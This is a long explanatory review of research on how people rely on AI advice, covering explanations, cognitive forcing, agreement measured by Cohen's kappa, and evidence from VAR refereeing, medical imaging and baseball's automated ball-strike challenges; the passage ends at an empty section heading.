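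People changed a right answer to a wrong one for an average of 1.0 of the 12 cars, and a wrong answer to a right one for 0.6. The researchers then analysed how these changes related to people's answers on a questionnaire. Those who felt that they understood the system's reasoning were directly less likely to abandon a right answer. But they also tended to think the system more competent and more responsible for the result, and both beliefs went with abandoning right answers more often. The coefficients for these three paths add up to

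−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173,

so the harmful paths outweighed the helpful one.

This result is only weak evidence against explanations. Seeing explanations raised people's sense of understanding by only 0.192 on the same scale, which implies an overall effect on abandoned right answers of about 0.192 × 0.173 ≈ 0.03, close to zero. The researchers also randomized only the explanations, not the feelings of understanding, competence and responsibility, so people who generally trust machines might have rated all three highly and also followed the advice more.

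The rule would have predicted little benefit from explanations here. Participants rated the task's difficulty 5.8 out of 7, and someone who doesn't know how far mileage should lower a price can't tell whether the system has given mileage too much weight.

Written reasons from a language model were no better at helping people reject wrong advice in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and on each task three of the four groups also saw a reason it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

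None of the styles detectably changed accuracy. Neutral reasons made people follow the prediction more often than they did without a reason, and much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive reasons didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the language unconvincing. Their clearest effect was to make people take much longer to answer.

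Words appeared one at a time, about 0.06 seconds apart on average, so a 25-word reason would have been complete in under two seconds. Timing started only then, so most of the six seconds needed to read the reason would have counted toward the response time. Yet neutral reasons didn't clearly slow people down. They either skimmed the reasons or read them instead of studying the facts about the student. In both cases, the reasons didn't lead them to check more.

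These reasons also fail the third condition. The model based them on the same table of facts that participants had, and it could find support there for either answer. For example, a student's five to ten hours of weekly study and two missed classes could support predicting a pass, while the same student's moderate family relationships and parents without degrees could support predicting a fail.

### A field experiment with 228 evaluators

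The most realistic of these experiments took place in a competition for new ideas. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw AI recommendations without reasons, and some saw recommendations with written rationales. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

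In the study by Lane and colleagues, evaluators had to screen proposals quickly, and the written rationales led them to rely more on the AI system rather than oversee it more closely. Lane and colleagues also warn that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. Evaluators had no quick way to test a rationale because, as with a borderline tackle, nobody could look up the right answer when the decision was due.

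*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations did not significantly change this. A smaller meta-analysis from 2022 also found that adding explanations to the AI's predictions improved decisions little compared with showing the predictions alone.

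An average effect near zero is consistent with both accounts. It could mean that explanations never matter, or that their effects in cases like the large mazes and cases like the logic questions cancel out. The individual experiments favour the second possibility, because explanations reduced over-reliance when people could see the error for themselves and seldom did otherwise.

### Remedies and what they cost in seconds

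If people skip the checking, one remedy is to make skipping harder. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

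The researchers compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ones that showed the advice and explanation immediately. One forcing design made people decide before they saw the advice. Another held the advice back for 30 seconds while showing a message that the AI was processing the image. The third showed the advice only to people who clicked for it.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
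|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the table implies that accuracy on right advice was about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72% with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. People who had to think harder rejected more wrong advice, but also some right advice. They also tended to like least the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

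Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so a league would have no reason to choose the slowest. A 30-second wait on each of the 4.4 incidents that VARs check in an average match would add over two minutes. Holding back the advice while the VAR watches the footage would add much less time. If the VAR normally spends 30 seconds on the angles before forming a view, advice that arrives after that would lengthen the check only by the time needed to consider it.

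Explanations on request take even less time. If a VAR asks for a 25-word reason in one check out of three, this adds an average of about two seconds per check. The evidence for them is mixed, though. Cau and Spano (2025) report in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* that, in one of their earlier experiments, no type of on-request explanation significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. An official who is already convinced also has little reason to ask for an explanation.

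A partial explanation gives the official a starting point but no conclusion. For the tackle on the winger's ankle, it might be "Camera 7, ankle contact, sole of the boot", which takes two seconds to read and leaves the VAR to decide on the card. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested something related in their third study. In one version, the highlighted route stopped at a wall, which left the answer visibly unsupported. In another, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue.

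Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could still be around 7%. The route that stopped at the wall did better than no explanation, but not clearly better than the ordinary highlight. Both versions also required the software to detect that its route had crossed a wall. A system that advises on fouls could withhold its recommendation if it could detect that its reasoning had failed. Because offside software can measure a narrow margin, it can sometimes do this, as the "delay" message at the 2026 World Cup shows.

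Another option is to explain the alternative too. When their system's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for both answers instead of only the recommended one. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, but they were not reliably more accurate, since doubting the advice didn't give them the right answer. A VAR would also need over 12 seconds to read two 25-word reasons, one for a yellow card and one for a red.

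| Remedy | Likely extra time for a VAR | Evidence on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | About 14 seconds, from the alien-doctor experiment | Less over-reliance |
| Advice held back for 30 seconds | 0 to 30 seconds, depending on what the VAR does meanwhile | Less over-reliance |
| Explanation on request | About 6 seconds when requested | Mixed |
| Partial explanation of eight words | About 2 seconds of reading | Promising in mazes, untested on fouls |
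| Reasons for two different calls | About 12 seconds of reading | Less agreement in doubtful cases, no reliable gain in accuracy |

Evidence conflicts on whether the remedy should be matched to the person. Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people with high scores more. Cau and Spano reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications, and compared explanations of the individual case with general summaries of how the system worked. When the system was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of the individual case appeared to protect people with low scores and mislead those with high ones. That finding rests on only 133 decisions.

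### Long experiments and single incidents

A fair objection to nearly all of these experiments is that they are tedious. Bansal and colleagues' workers judged 50 reviews in a row and may have stopped checking the advice because they were bored. A VAR handles a few incidents in a match, often many minutes apart, and the result matters to the players and the crowd.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested the objection with the professions task. Their 47 participants each classified 50 biographies in ten blocks of five. Each block had exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance during the experiment. Some participants did all ten blocks in one sitting, while others waited at least an hour between blocks.

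When people worked in a single sitting, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, so they were clearly putting in less effort. But over-reliance was higher on average among people who worked in short sessions. It fell over time only for those in short sessions who saw no explanations, and only slightly.

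The result is hard to interpret because participants found the ten separate sessions annoying, so the design may not have removed the tedium. The sample was also small. Highlights added an estimated 1.7 seconds per biography, which could easily be due to chance. People might also rely more on a system as they grow used to it, however the tasks are spaced. Officials who work with the same system all season would then be at risk too. At 4.4 checks per match, a VAR would reach 50 checks after about 11 matches.

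Other results suggest that long series of decisions aren't the only cause. In the car-price experiment, people made only 12 decisions and still gave up more right answers than they gained. The evaluators in Lane and colleagues' study made about 13 each and relied more on the AI system when it gave reasons.

The stakes are a better reason to expect officials to be more careful. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong exits with 50 cents at stake than with 1 cent, and a VAR has far more to lose. But the rarity of errors is a reason to expect officials to be less careful. In these experiments the advice was wrong in between a sixth and a half of cases, often enough to keep people alert. An offside system makes obvious mistakes much less often, and a VAR who has seen hundreds of correct lines may look less closely at the next one.

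Researchers could test both effects with working officials by sending each VAR a few clips a week over a season, with only an occasional wrong recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which people see the prediction and its explanation at separate stages of the same decision. The VAR would record a call alone, another after seeing the recommendation and a third after seeing the explanation. Comparing the calls would show whether the explanation led the VAR to correct a mistake or make one, and time stamps would show how many seconds the explanation added.

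## Agreement between officials, with and without AI advice

A league also wants different officials to make the same call on the same kind of tackle. If one VAR recommends a red card for studs on the ankle on Saturday and another lets a yellow card stand on Sunday, at least one club will feel cheated, even if both calls are defensible. Explanations that help each official catch wrong advice should increase agreement. But agreement also rises when everyone follows the same advice without checking it, so an increase is hard to interpret without also measuring accuracy.

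### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of incidents on which two officials give the same call. It makes them look more consistent than they are, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of incidents on which they agree and *e* the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

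A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two referees each call a foul without a card on 40% of clips, a yellow card on 30%, no offence on 20% and a red card on 10%. If they handed out these calls without looking at the clips, they would match on

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

of them. If they actually match on 45%, kappa is 0.15 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.21, about a fifth of the way from chance to full agreement.

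The same kappa can come from different rates of raw agreement. Referees who agree on 60% of clips also have a kappa of about 0.21 if they would agree on 49% by chance, as they might when most clips show routine fouls. A kappa from a collection with many red cards therefore isn't directly comparable with one from ordinary matches.

Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so yellow against red counts as much as no offence against red. Medical researchers often use linear weights instead. On football's four-step scale, yellow against red would then count as a third of a disagreement and no offence against red as a whole one. For more than two raters, researchers either average Cohen's kappa over every pair or use Fleiss' kappa.

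### How far referees agree without advice

The 2024 paper on VARS, from the University of Liège, also measured how well people agree. Held and colleagues showed 77 incidents to 15 certified referees, each with at least 200 official games, and to 15 football players. Everyone saw three camera angles at once and could replay the five-second clips, slow them down or step through the frames, with no time limit. They then chose a type of foul and one of the four levels of severity.

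The average kappa for severity was 0.213 among referees and 0.223 among players. Held and colleagues don't report raw agreement, so the 45% and 30% in the example are just one combination that would give the referees' figure.

The seven referees who officiated in their country's top league were unanimous on 16% of the incidents. The other eight, whom the researchers call referee talents, were unanimous on 2%, partly because eight people are a little less likely than seven to all agree. Even the top-level referees split three ways on 28% of the incidents. In one clip that divided the referees three ways, the defender played the ball. Some referees ruled out a foul for that reason, while others gave a yellow card because the defender had disregarded the danger to the opponent.

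Haste can't explain this disagreement, because the referees took an average of 38 seconds per clip and could have taken longer. They had seen all the footage and still disagreed about how to interpret the Laws.

The referees matched the reference answer for severity on about 60% of clips, the players on 58% and VARS on 51%. Referees were more confident in these calls than players, averaging 3.7 against 3.3 on a five-point scale, but weren't reliably more accurate.

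"Accurate" here means agreeing with one professional referee, who annotated the collection that supplied the clips, according to *Enhancing Football Refereeing with AI*. The 60% is therefore the rate at which 15 other referees agreed with that one. When an incident splits seven top-level referees three ways, it is hard to say that the annotator's decision is the right one. VARS was also trained on that referee's annotations and probably learned some personal habits along with the Laws, so its 51% may overstate how often another expert would agree with it.

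### Four ways of giving referees advice

The Liège group then tested whether advice from VARS changes referees' calls, and presented the results at the MathSport conference in Luxembourg in June 2025. Four groups of 20 referees judged 25 incidents, each shown from three angles, and decided whether there was a foul and how severe it was. One group had no advice, another saw the VARS recommendation on every clip, a third saw it only when the model was confident, and the fourth could ask for it.

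Referees with VARS support were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident than those who worked alone, and they agreed with each other more. This is the most direct evidence that AI advice makes referees more consistent.

This evidence is also limited. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so kappa could have risen from 0.21 to 0.30 or to 0.60. It reports the three kinds of support together, so readers can't tell whether advice on request worked as well as constant advice. It gives no time limit, mentions no explanations in the experiment and omits how often referees accepted wrong recommendations. A full paper might supply these details, but the University of Liège's *Publications about 'Referee'* lists only the conference contribution.

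The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. The 25 clips probably came from the same collection as before, in which case one referee supplied both the reference answers and the system's training labels. People who followed the system would then have moved towards that referee's habits, and would have scored as more accurate and more consistent even if a panel of other experts preferred their original calls.

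Low and colleagues ran the other recent experiment on AI advice for football referees. They report that people took longer over foul decisions with two AI teammates than with one, and that accuracy and confidence didn't change. Their published summary doesn't mention agreement between officials.

### Why agreement alone proves little

Two people who take advice from the same source will agree more, even if the source is worse than they are. Suppose two referees agree with each other on 45% of incidents, and each agrees with the AI system on 45% too. If each then adopts the system's call on an independently chosen random half of the incidents, they will agree with each other on about 59%.

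On a quarter of the incidents both adopt the system's call, so they always agree. On the other three quarters at least one of them keeps an independent call, and they agree 45% of the time as before. Overall agreement is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59.

If chance agreement stays at 30%, kappa rises from 0.21 to 0.41. Now suppose the referees are right 60% of the time and the system 51%, as in the Liège study. Each referee's accuracy becomes

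0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.51 ≈ 0.56.

A league that tracked only kappa would see it nearly double, but would miss that its referees were making four or five more mistakes in every 100 calls. Referees who adopted every AI recommendation would agree perfectly and be right 51% of the time.

Agreement also depends on how the system delivers its advice. In the example, the referees adopt the system's call on different incidents. If both saw advice on the same half of the incidents and always followed it, they would agree on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 73% of incidents. Their accuracy would not change if the advice were no better than usual. This could produce differences between the Liège groups, because a system that gives advice only when it is confident gives everyone advice on the same clips, while referees who have to ask for advice will ask on different ones. The advice given only when the system is confident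 should also be better, provided that its confidence is a reasonable guide to whether it is right.

Random adoption is a harsh assumption, because a referee with a replay will reject some bad advice. Imagine 100 incidents on which a referee and the system have the accuracy and agreement given above:

| | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both right | 36 |
| Only the referee right | 24 |
| Only the system right | 15 |
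| Both wrong, same call | 9 |
| Both wrong, different calls | 16 |

The system alone is right on 15 incidents, and the referee alone is right on 24. A referee who defers to the system at random on half of these disagreements corrects 7.5 calls on average, but gets wrong 12 that were right. A referee who defers on 12 of the 15 and only 6 of the 24 gets 66 incidents right overall, more than either the referee or the system would alone. Advice improves the referee's accuracy only if the referee accepts good corrections at more than 1.6 times the rate of bad ones.

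*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compares ways of combining human and AI judgments on ten datasets, attributes the weak results of AI advice mainly to people's inability to tell right advice from wrong. It tests an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge independently and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tiebreakers tended to side with the system when it was right, but people who saw the system's advice after forming their own view seldom changed their minds, even when they should have.

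The AI systems in those datasets were right 77% of the time, so tiebreakers had much more accurate advice than VARS would give them. Football could try the same arrangement, with the referee and the system making separate calls and a VAR deciding between them. The VAR would have to watch the footage before hearing either call, which is difficult in a live match because everyone sees the referee's decision.

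### Pathologists and radiologists

Medical studies often measure agreement and accuracy together. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists grade 115 slides of throat biopsies on a four-step scale from harmless tissue to invasive cancer. Each graded them once with AI help and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. With help, they saw the system's grade and its confidence, and could switch on and off a heatmap of the regions behind the grade.

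The average weighted kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Almost all the gain came from slides on which the system was confident, where kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81. On the low-confidence slides it stayed at about 0.53. This fits the idea of showing referees advice only when the model is confident.

Accuracy also improved, at least for the most serious diagnosis. The pathologists recognised invasive cancer in 83% of readings without the system and 89% with it. But the remaining errors were more alike. Of the 35 readings that missed cancer with AI help, 19 were of the same six slides, which the system had also got wrong. Some pathologists had found the cancer on several of those slides when they worked alone. The system had marked its grades for all six as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists still followed them.

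VARS learned from very few red-card fouls, so a system like it might have this kind of shared blind spot and tend to recommend a yellow card for one rare but dangerous type of tackle. VARs in different matches might then all let the same error stand, which would raise the league's consistency figures.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counterexample to random adoption. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 107 X-ray examinations of children with a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. The AI system, which drew boxes around suspected fractures, was less accurate than the radiologists working alone (75% against an average of 83%). With its help, they reached 91%, and their average kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.74.

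When radiologists changed their verdict on an image, they moved towards the system's answer about three quarters of the time, and 83% of those changes were correct. The system helped mostly when a radiologist who had suspected a fracture saw that the system had not marked it, looked again and dropped the suspicion. The average number of fracture-free examinations that a radiologist reported as fractured fell from 9.9 to 4.7 out of 42. However, the radiologists also dropped some real fractures, and the average number missed rose from 41 to 47 out of 206. All seven radiologists worked without the system first and with it at least eight weeks later, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

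Near-perfect agreement can be less reassuring than it seems. *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two pathologists and three medical students scored 50 breast cancers by eye, and again four weeks later with software that counted the stained cells. Among other things, they judged whether more than 15% of the tumour cells carried Ki67, a marker of cell division. On that judgement, kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.92 among the students and from 0.58 to 1.00 between the pathologists.

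Students with two hours of training in scoring these markers thus agreed almost as well as specialists. This could be because the software counts cells better than people do, or because people copied the number on the screen. Solass and colleagues say they can't exclude anchoring, and they didn't measure accuracy. The software's Ki67 result differed from the original clinical report in 11 of the 50 cases, and nobody re-examined those cases to find out which was right. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

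The gain varies across four smaller or less fully reported comparisons. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* and *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* report clear gains. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports small gains that could be due to chance, and *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* reports no gain on the main score.

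| Task and readers | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | Kendall's tau-b | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Children's hip fractures, five clinicians | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Mammograms, junior residents | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Mammograms, senior residents | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mammograms, consultants | Kappa | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Prostate scans, six radiologists | Fleiss' kappa | 0.58 | 0.57 |

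Kendall's tau-b measures how similarly people rank cases, so the first row isn't on the same scale as the others. The ultrasound readers also became faster, taking 23 seconds per image instead of 40. VARs might get a similar speedup if their system were good enough, although they have many more images to search.

The mammography study also counted who was right when a radiologist and the system disagreed. The system was right in 55% of disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents, so always deferring to it would improve a junior resident's accuracy considerably and a consultant's very little. In the football example, there are 39 incidents where only the referee or only the system is right. The system is right on 15 of them (38%), so a referee who always deferred to it would be less accurate.

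### Do reasons add to agreement?

Most of these medical systems showed a verdict with a supporting display, such as a heatmap, boxes or coloured cells. None of the studies compared the verdict alone with the verdict plus its display, so it is unclear which of the two increased agreement.

Researchers have seldom studied whether AI advice changes how often officials agree with one another. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. It sorts the outcomes into six kinds, including trust, diagnostic accuracy and clinicians' preferences, but none of the six is agreement between clinicians. Only six of the studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice, and of those, two found a benefit and two found harm. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the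 studies, which leaves few pairs of clinicians to compare.

The closest test comes from judgments about news. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 online workers whether articles leaned left, centre or right. The workers answered, saw a label from the language model GPT-4 with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and answered again. Agreement rose from 0.20 to 0.29 with brief explanations and to 0.32 with detailed ones. Initial agreement was about as low as the Liège referees' kappa, and reasonable people differ about political slant, as they do about the severity of a tackle.

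The odds that people switched their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones, but agreement rose only slightly more. People also moved towards the model's label when it contradicted the reference label for the publisher, and they became more confident whether or not the model was reliable. Since everyone saw a label along with the explanation, the label alone might have produced much of the rise in agreement.

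An experiment could test whether reasons help referees judge or only persuade them to follow the AI. One group would see only the recommendation, and another would also see a reason for it. A panel of referees would set the reference answers, and the researchers would compute agreement separately for clips where the recommendation was right and clips where it was wrong. Reasons would be helping referees judge if they raised agreement only where the recommendation was right, and only persuading them if they raised it just as much where it was wrong.

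Showing referees past cases, as Jacobus and colleagues want to do, might increase agreement between officials without recommending a decision. But the referees who decided those cases also disagreed with each other. Suppose 60% of referees would give a yellow card for a certain kind of tackle and 40% would give no card. Three precedents, each decided by a different referee, would all show a yellow card 22% of the time and no card 6% of the time. The other 72% of the time, the precedents would conflict and the referee would have to choose between them.

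Choosing suitable precedents is also harder than matching labels. When Jacobus and colleagues trained their models on each foul's categories, such as the type of action and the severity, the models got better at finding clips in the same categories but improved only modestly at finding clips that people accepted as real precedents.

### One official's steadiness

Agreement between officials is different from the consistency of a single official. Two referees can each be consistent and still disagree if, for a late tackle that catches the ankle, one always gives a yellow card and the other always gives only a free kick.

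Showing referees the same clips twice, some weeks apart, would separate differences in their standards from each referee's own inconsistency. Two referees who applied the same standard and were equally consistent from day to day would agree with each other as often as with their own earlier calls. If referees repeated their own call on 80% of clips but matched each other on only 45%, the 35-point gap would come from different standards, which shared training or a shared AI system could narrow. The remaining 20 points of disagreement would come from each referee's own inconsistency. Held and colleagues report no repeat viewing of the clips, so we can't divide the Liège referees' disagreement this way. In baseball, researchers have records of enough pitches to study how consistently each umpire applies the edge of the strike zone.

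The prostate study suggests that people can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree a lot with each other. Six radiologists rated how suspicious each scan looked, with and without AI support, and each one's two sets of ratings matched with a kappa above 0.95. The AI changed almost nothing, and each radiologist was evidently consistent, unless they remembered their earlier scores. Radiologists with the same level of experience also agreed well, with kappas from 0.83 to 0.90, but the kappa for all six together was only 0.58, so much of the disagreement was between radiologists with different levels of experience. Agreement was lowest on the middle score of 3, where kappa without AI was 0.19, compared with 0.74 on the top score. Football referees probably also disagree most about borderline tackles.

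Football referees are also expected to be consistent within a match, and this can conflict with agreement across matches. Referees have some discretion over how much contact to allow. The University of Queensland (2026) reports the view of FIFA's refereeing chief, Collina, that the VAR has to adjust to the way the referee is handling the match, so that if the referee allows strong contact, the VAR does too. An AI system trained on fouls from many matches would apply one standard to all of them. If it recommended a penalty in the 80th minute for contact that the referee had allowed since kick-off, following the recommendation would bring the referee closer to other referees but depart from the standard the players had adapted to during the match.

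## How umpires' calls change when a machine can overrule them

Like football referees, baseball umpires have long had some freedom to set their own standard for a game. They lost part of that freedom in 2026, when Major League Baseball (MLB) began using a camera system to make the final decision on any pitch that a player disputes. The system doesn't advise umpires, so it can affect their calls only through the prospect of a public correction and what they see after being corrected.

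Researchers in baseball and tennis have checked officials' calls against camera measurements, but nobody randomly assigned the officials to work with or without the machine.

### From the pitch to the ruling

When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above the plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. Under the Automated Ball-Strike system, or ABS, a disputed call goes through four steps:

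1. The umpire calls the pitch a ball or a strike.
2. The batter, pitcher or catcher taps their cap or helmet within about two seconds to challenge the call. Nobody else may challenge, and the dugout may not help.
3. The stadium screen and the broadcast show an animation of the pitch and its measured position.
4. The system's ruling confirms or replaces the call, and the umpire announces the updated count, as Newsday describes.

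Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call. MLB's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), reports that challenges in 2025 spring training averaged 13.8 seconds. Games averaged 4.1 challenges, which added about 57 seconds per game.

The animation lasts roughly ten seconds, according to *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026). It shows the simulated flight of the pitch from the umpire's viewpoint, then from other angles, and ends with a close-up of the ball at the edge of the zone. If the pitch was a ball, a number shows how far it missed.

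This is a minimal explanation, since it gives a position and no reasoning. It is also faithful, because the same position decides the ruling. The umpire sees it only after making the call, so it delays the game but not the umpire's decision. Umpires might still take longer over pitches they expect players to dispute, but neither the baseball researchers nor the tennis researchers timed the calls.

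Like the offside animation, the close-up shows a sharper edge than the cameras can measure. Wang and colleagues cite league officials who put the system's median error at 0.17 inches and were 99% confident that it was within 0.48 inches. A pitch that appears to miss by a tenth of an inch may therefore have touched the zone.

The zone on the screen also differs from the one umpires learned. The old rulebook described a three-dimensional box whose height depended on the batter's stance. ABS uses a flat rectangle at the midpoint of the plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a six-foot batter, that is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

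MLB first tested a box-shaped strike zone. That zone counted some sharply dropping curveballs as strikes, though umpires rarely did. An MLB executive told Wang and colleagues that umpires had warned against calling these pitches strikes because nobody would believe the calls. MLB then switched to a flat zone and moved it from the front of the plate to the middle. The umpires' calls moved towards the machine's only after these changes had brought its zone closer to their habits.

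### Where an umpire puts the edge

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* analyses 4,114,256 pitches that 141 umpires called between 2015 and August 2026, and 8,447 challenges from 2026. ABS overturned 4,525 of the challenged calls, or 53.6%. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that 54% were overturned over the whole season and that catchers were far more successful than batters. As with the tennis challenges of 2006 and 2007, these percentages aren't the officials' error rate.

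To measure the umpires' own zone, the researchers modelled how likely a strike call is near each of its four edges. Let *d* be the distance in inches between a pitch and the edge of the ABS zone. It is 0 for a pitch that just touches the zone, negative for one that misses and positive for one further in. Then

chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*d* + α)/σ)).

The boundary position, α, is how far outside the ABS edge the umpire's own edge lies. A pitch exactly on the umpire's edge gets a strike call half the time. The transition width, σ, measures how gradually the calls change from ball to strike around that edge. An umpire with a larger σ more often gives different calls to nearly identical pitches.

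Suppose one pitch misses the zone by 0.8 inches and another is 0.8 inches inside it. With invented values for the umpire, the model gives these chances of a strike call:

| Umpire | α | σ | Pitch outside the zone | Pitch inside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 55% | 86% |
| Boundary moves in | 0.2 | 1.0 | 35% | 73% |
| Calls get sharper | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60% | 97% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 23% | 88% |

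For the pitch outside the zone, the starting umpire has (−0.8 + 1.0) ÷ 1.0 = 0.2, which gives a 55% chance of a wrong strike call. Moving the boundary in cuts that chance to 35%, but raises the chance of calling the pitch inside the zone a ball from 14% to 27%. Making the calls sharper without moving the boundary makes the wrong strike slightly more likely, because the umpire applies a misplaced boundary more consistently, so an official can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

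### What changed in 2026

The researchers drew a straight line through the yearly values from 2015 to 2025 and extended it to 2026. At the bottom, inside and outside edges, umpires' boundaries in 2026 were closer to the ABS zone than the trend predicted, while the top boundary was on trend. The transition width was on trend at all four edges, so umpires, who had been getting sharper for years, showed no detectable extra gain in sharpness with ABS.

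A separate estimate, in FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking*, puts the umpires' zone for a six-foot batter at about 454 square inches in 2025 and 439 in 2026. The ABS zone is almost the same size as the second figure. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, and the ball is 2.9 inches across, so the area that the ball's centre can pass through is about

(17 + 2.9) × (19.08 + 2.9) ≈ 437 square inches.

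Umpires also made wrong calls less often. On four-seam fastballs (the standard straight fastball) near the edge of the zone, they disagreed with the ABS zone on 27.1% of pitches in 2015 to 2025 and 19.9% in 2026. Nearly all of the improvement came from pitches outside the zone, where the share wrongly called strikes fell from 41.9% to 25.0%. The share of pitches inside the zone wrongly called balls stayed at about 15%. This most resembles the last row of the invented example, where the boundary moves in and the calls also get sharper.

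The other five pitch types followed a similar pattern, with wrong strike calls falling by between a third and a half. But umpires became worse at one kind of call, with wrong ball calls on changeups (slow pitches disguised as fastballs) rising from 13.3% to 18.1%.

These figures overstate what ABS could have achieved. The 27.1% is an average over eleven seasons in which umpires were improving, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. The drop for fastballs, however, was larger than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers also judged every season by the 2026 zone, which umpires weren't enforcing before then, so some of the old "errors" were probably good calls under the rules or customs of their time.

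Umpires have long called a wider zone at three balls and no strikes than at no balls and two strikes. They still did in 2026, but the zone shrank at both counts. At three balls and no strikes, this brought calls closer to the ABS zone. At two strikes, where the umpires' zone was already small, it could move its edge further inside the ABS zone.

Umpires' calls depended less on players' status in 2026, most clearly for batters. Before then, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several selections to the All-Star Game, the annual match for leading players, and a larger one for pitchers with such selections. The estimates pool all umpires, so they don't show whether umpires agreed with one another more, which is what kappa measures.

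### After an overturn

If the display teaches umpires something, their calls should shift after a correction. To test this, the researchers compared umpires' calls after successful challenges with their calls after failed challenges in the same game. They also checked whether any shift was limited to the edge of the strike zone where the disputed pitch had crossed.

After the automated ball-strike system (ABS) changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded on the edge nearest that pitch for the rest of the game. Chance would produce this result about one time in 70. After ABS changed a strike to a ball, the zone appeared to shrink on that edge, but chance would produce a shift of that size about one time in seven. The other three edges hardly moved. There was no detectable shift early in the umpire's next game, before any new overturn, although the estimates are too imprecise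 to rule out a small one.

An umpire might adjust for the evening and then return to old habits. But part of the shift may come from how the comparison is made. An overturned call is by definition wrong, and an upheld one right. If those pitches count among the calls before the ruling, the later calls will seem to have moved in the right direction even if the umpire changed nothing. The sample averaged fewer than eight calls per edge per game, so one pitch can noticeably affect the comparison. The apparent shift would also be confined to the disputed edge and disappear by the next game, like the observed one.

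Umpires also get little feedback of this kind. In 2024, players in Triple-A, the highest minor league, challenged about 1% of all pitches under similar rules. Many clear mistakes go uncorrected. In 2026, when an umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches and the team hurt by it still had a challenge, batters disputed the call 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers did so 31% to 65% of the time.

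### Why ABS may not be the cause

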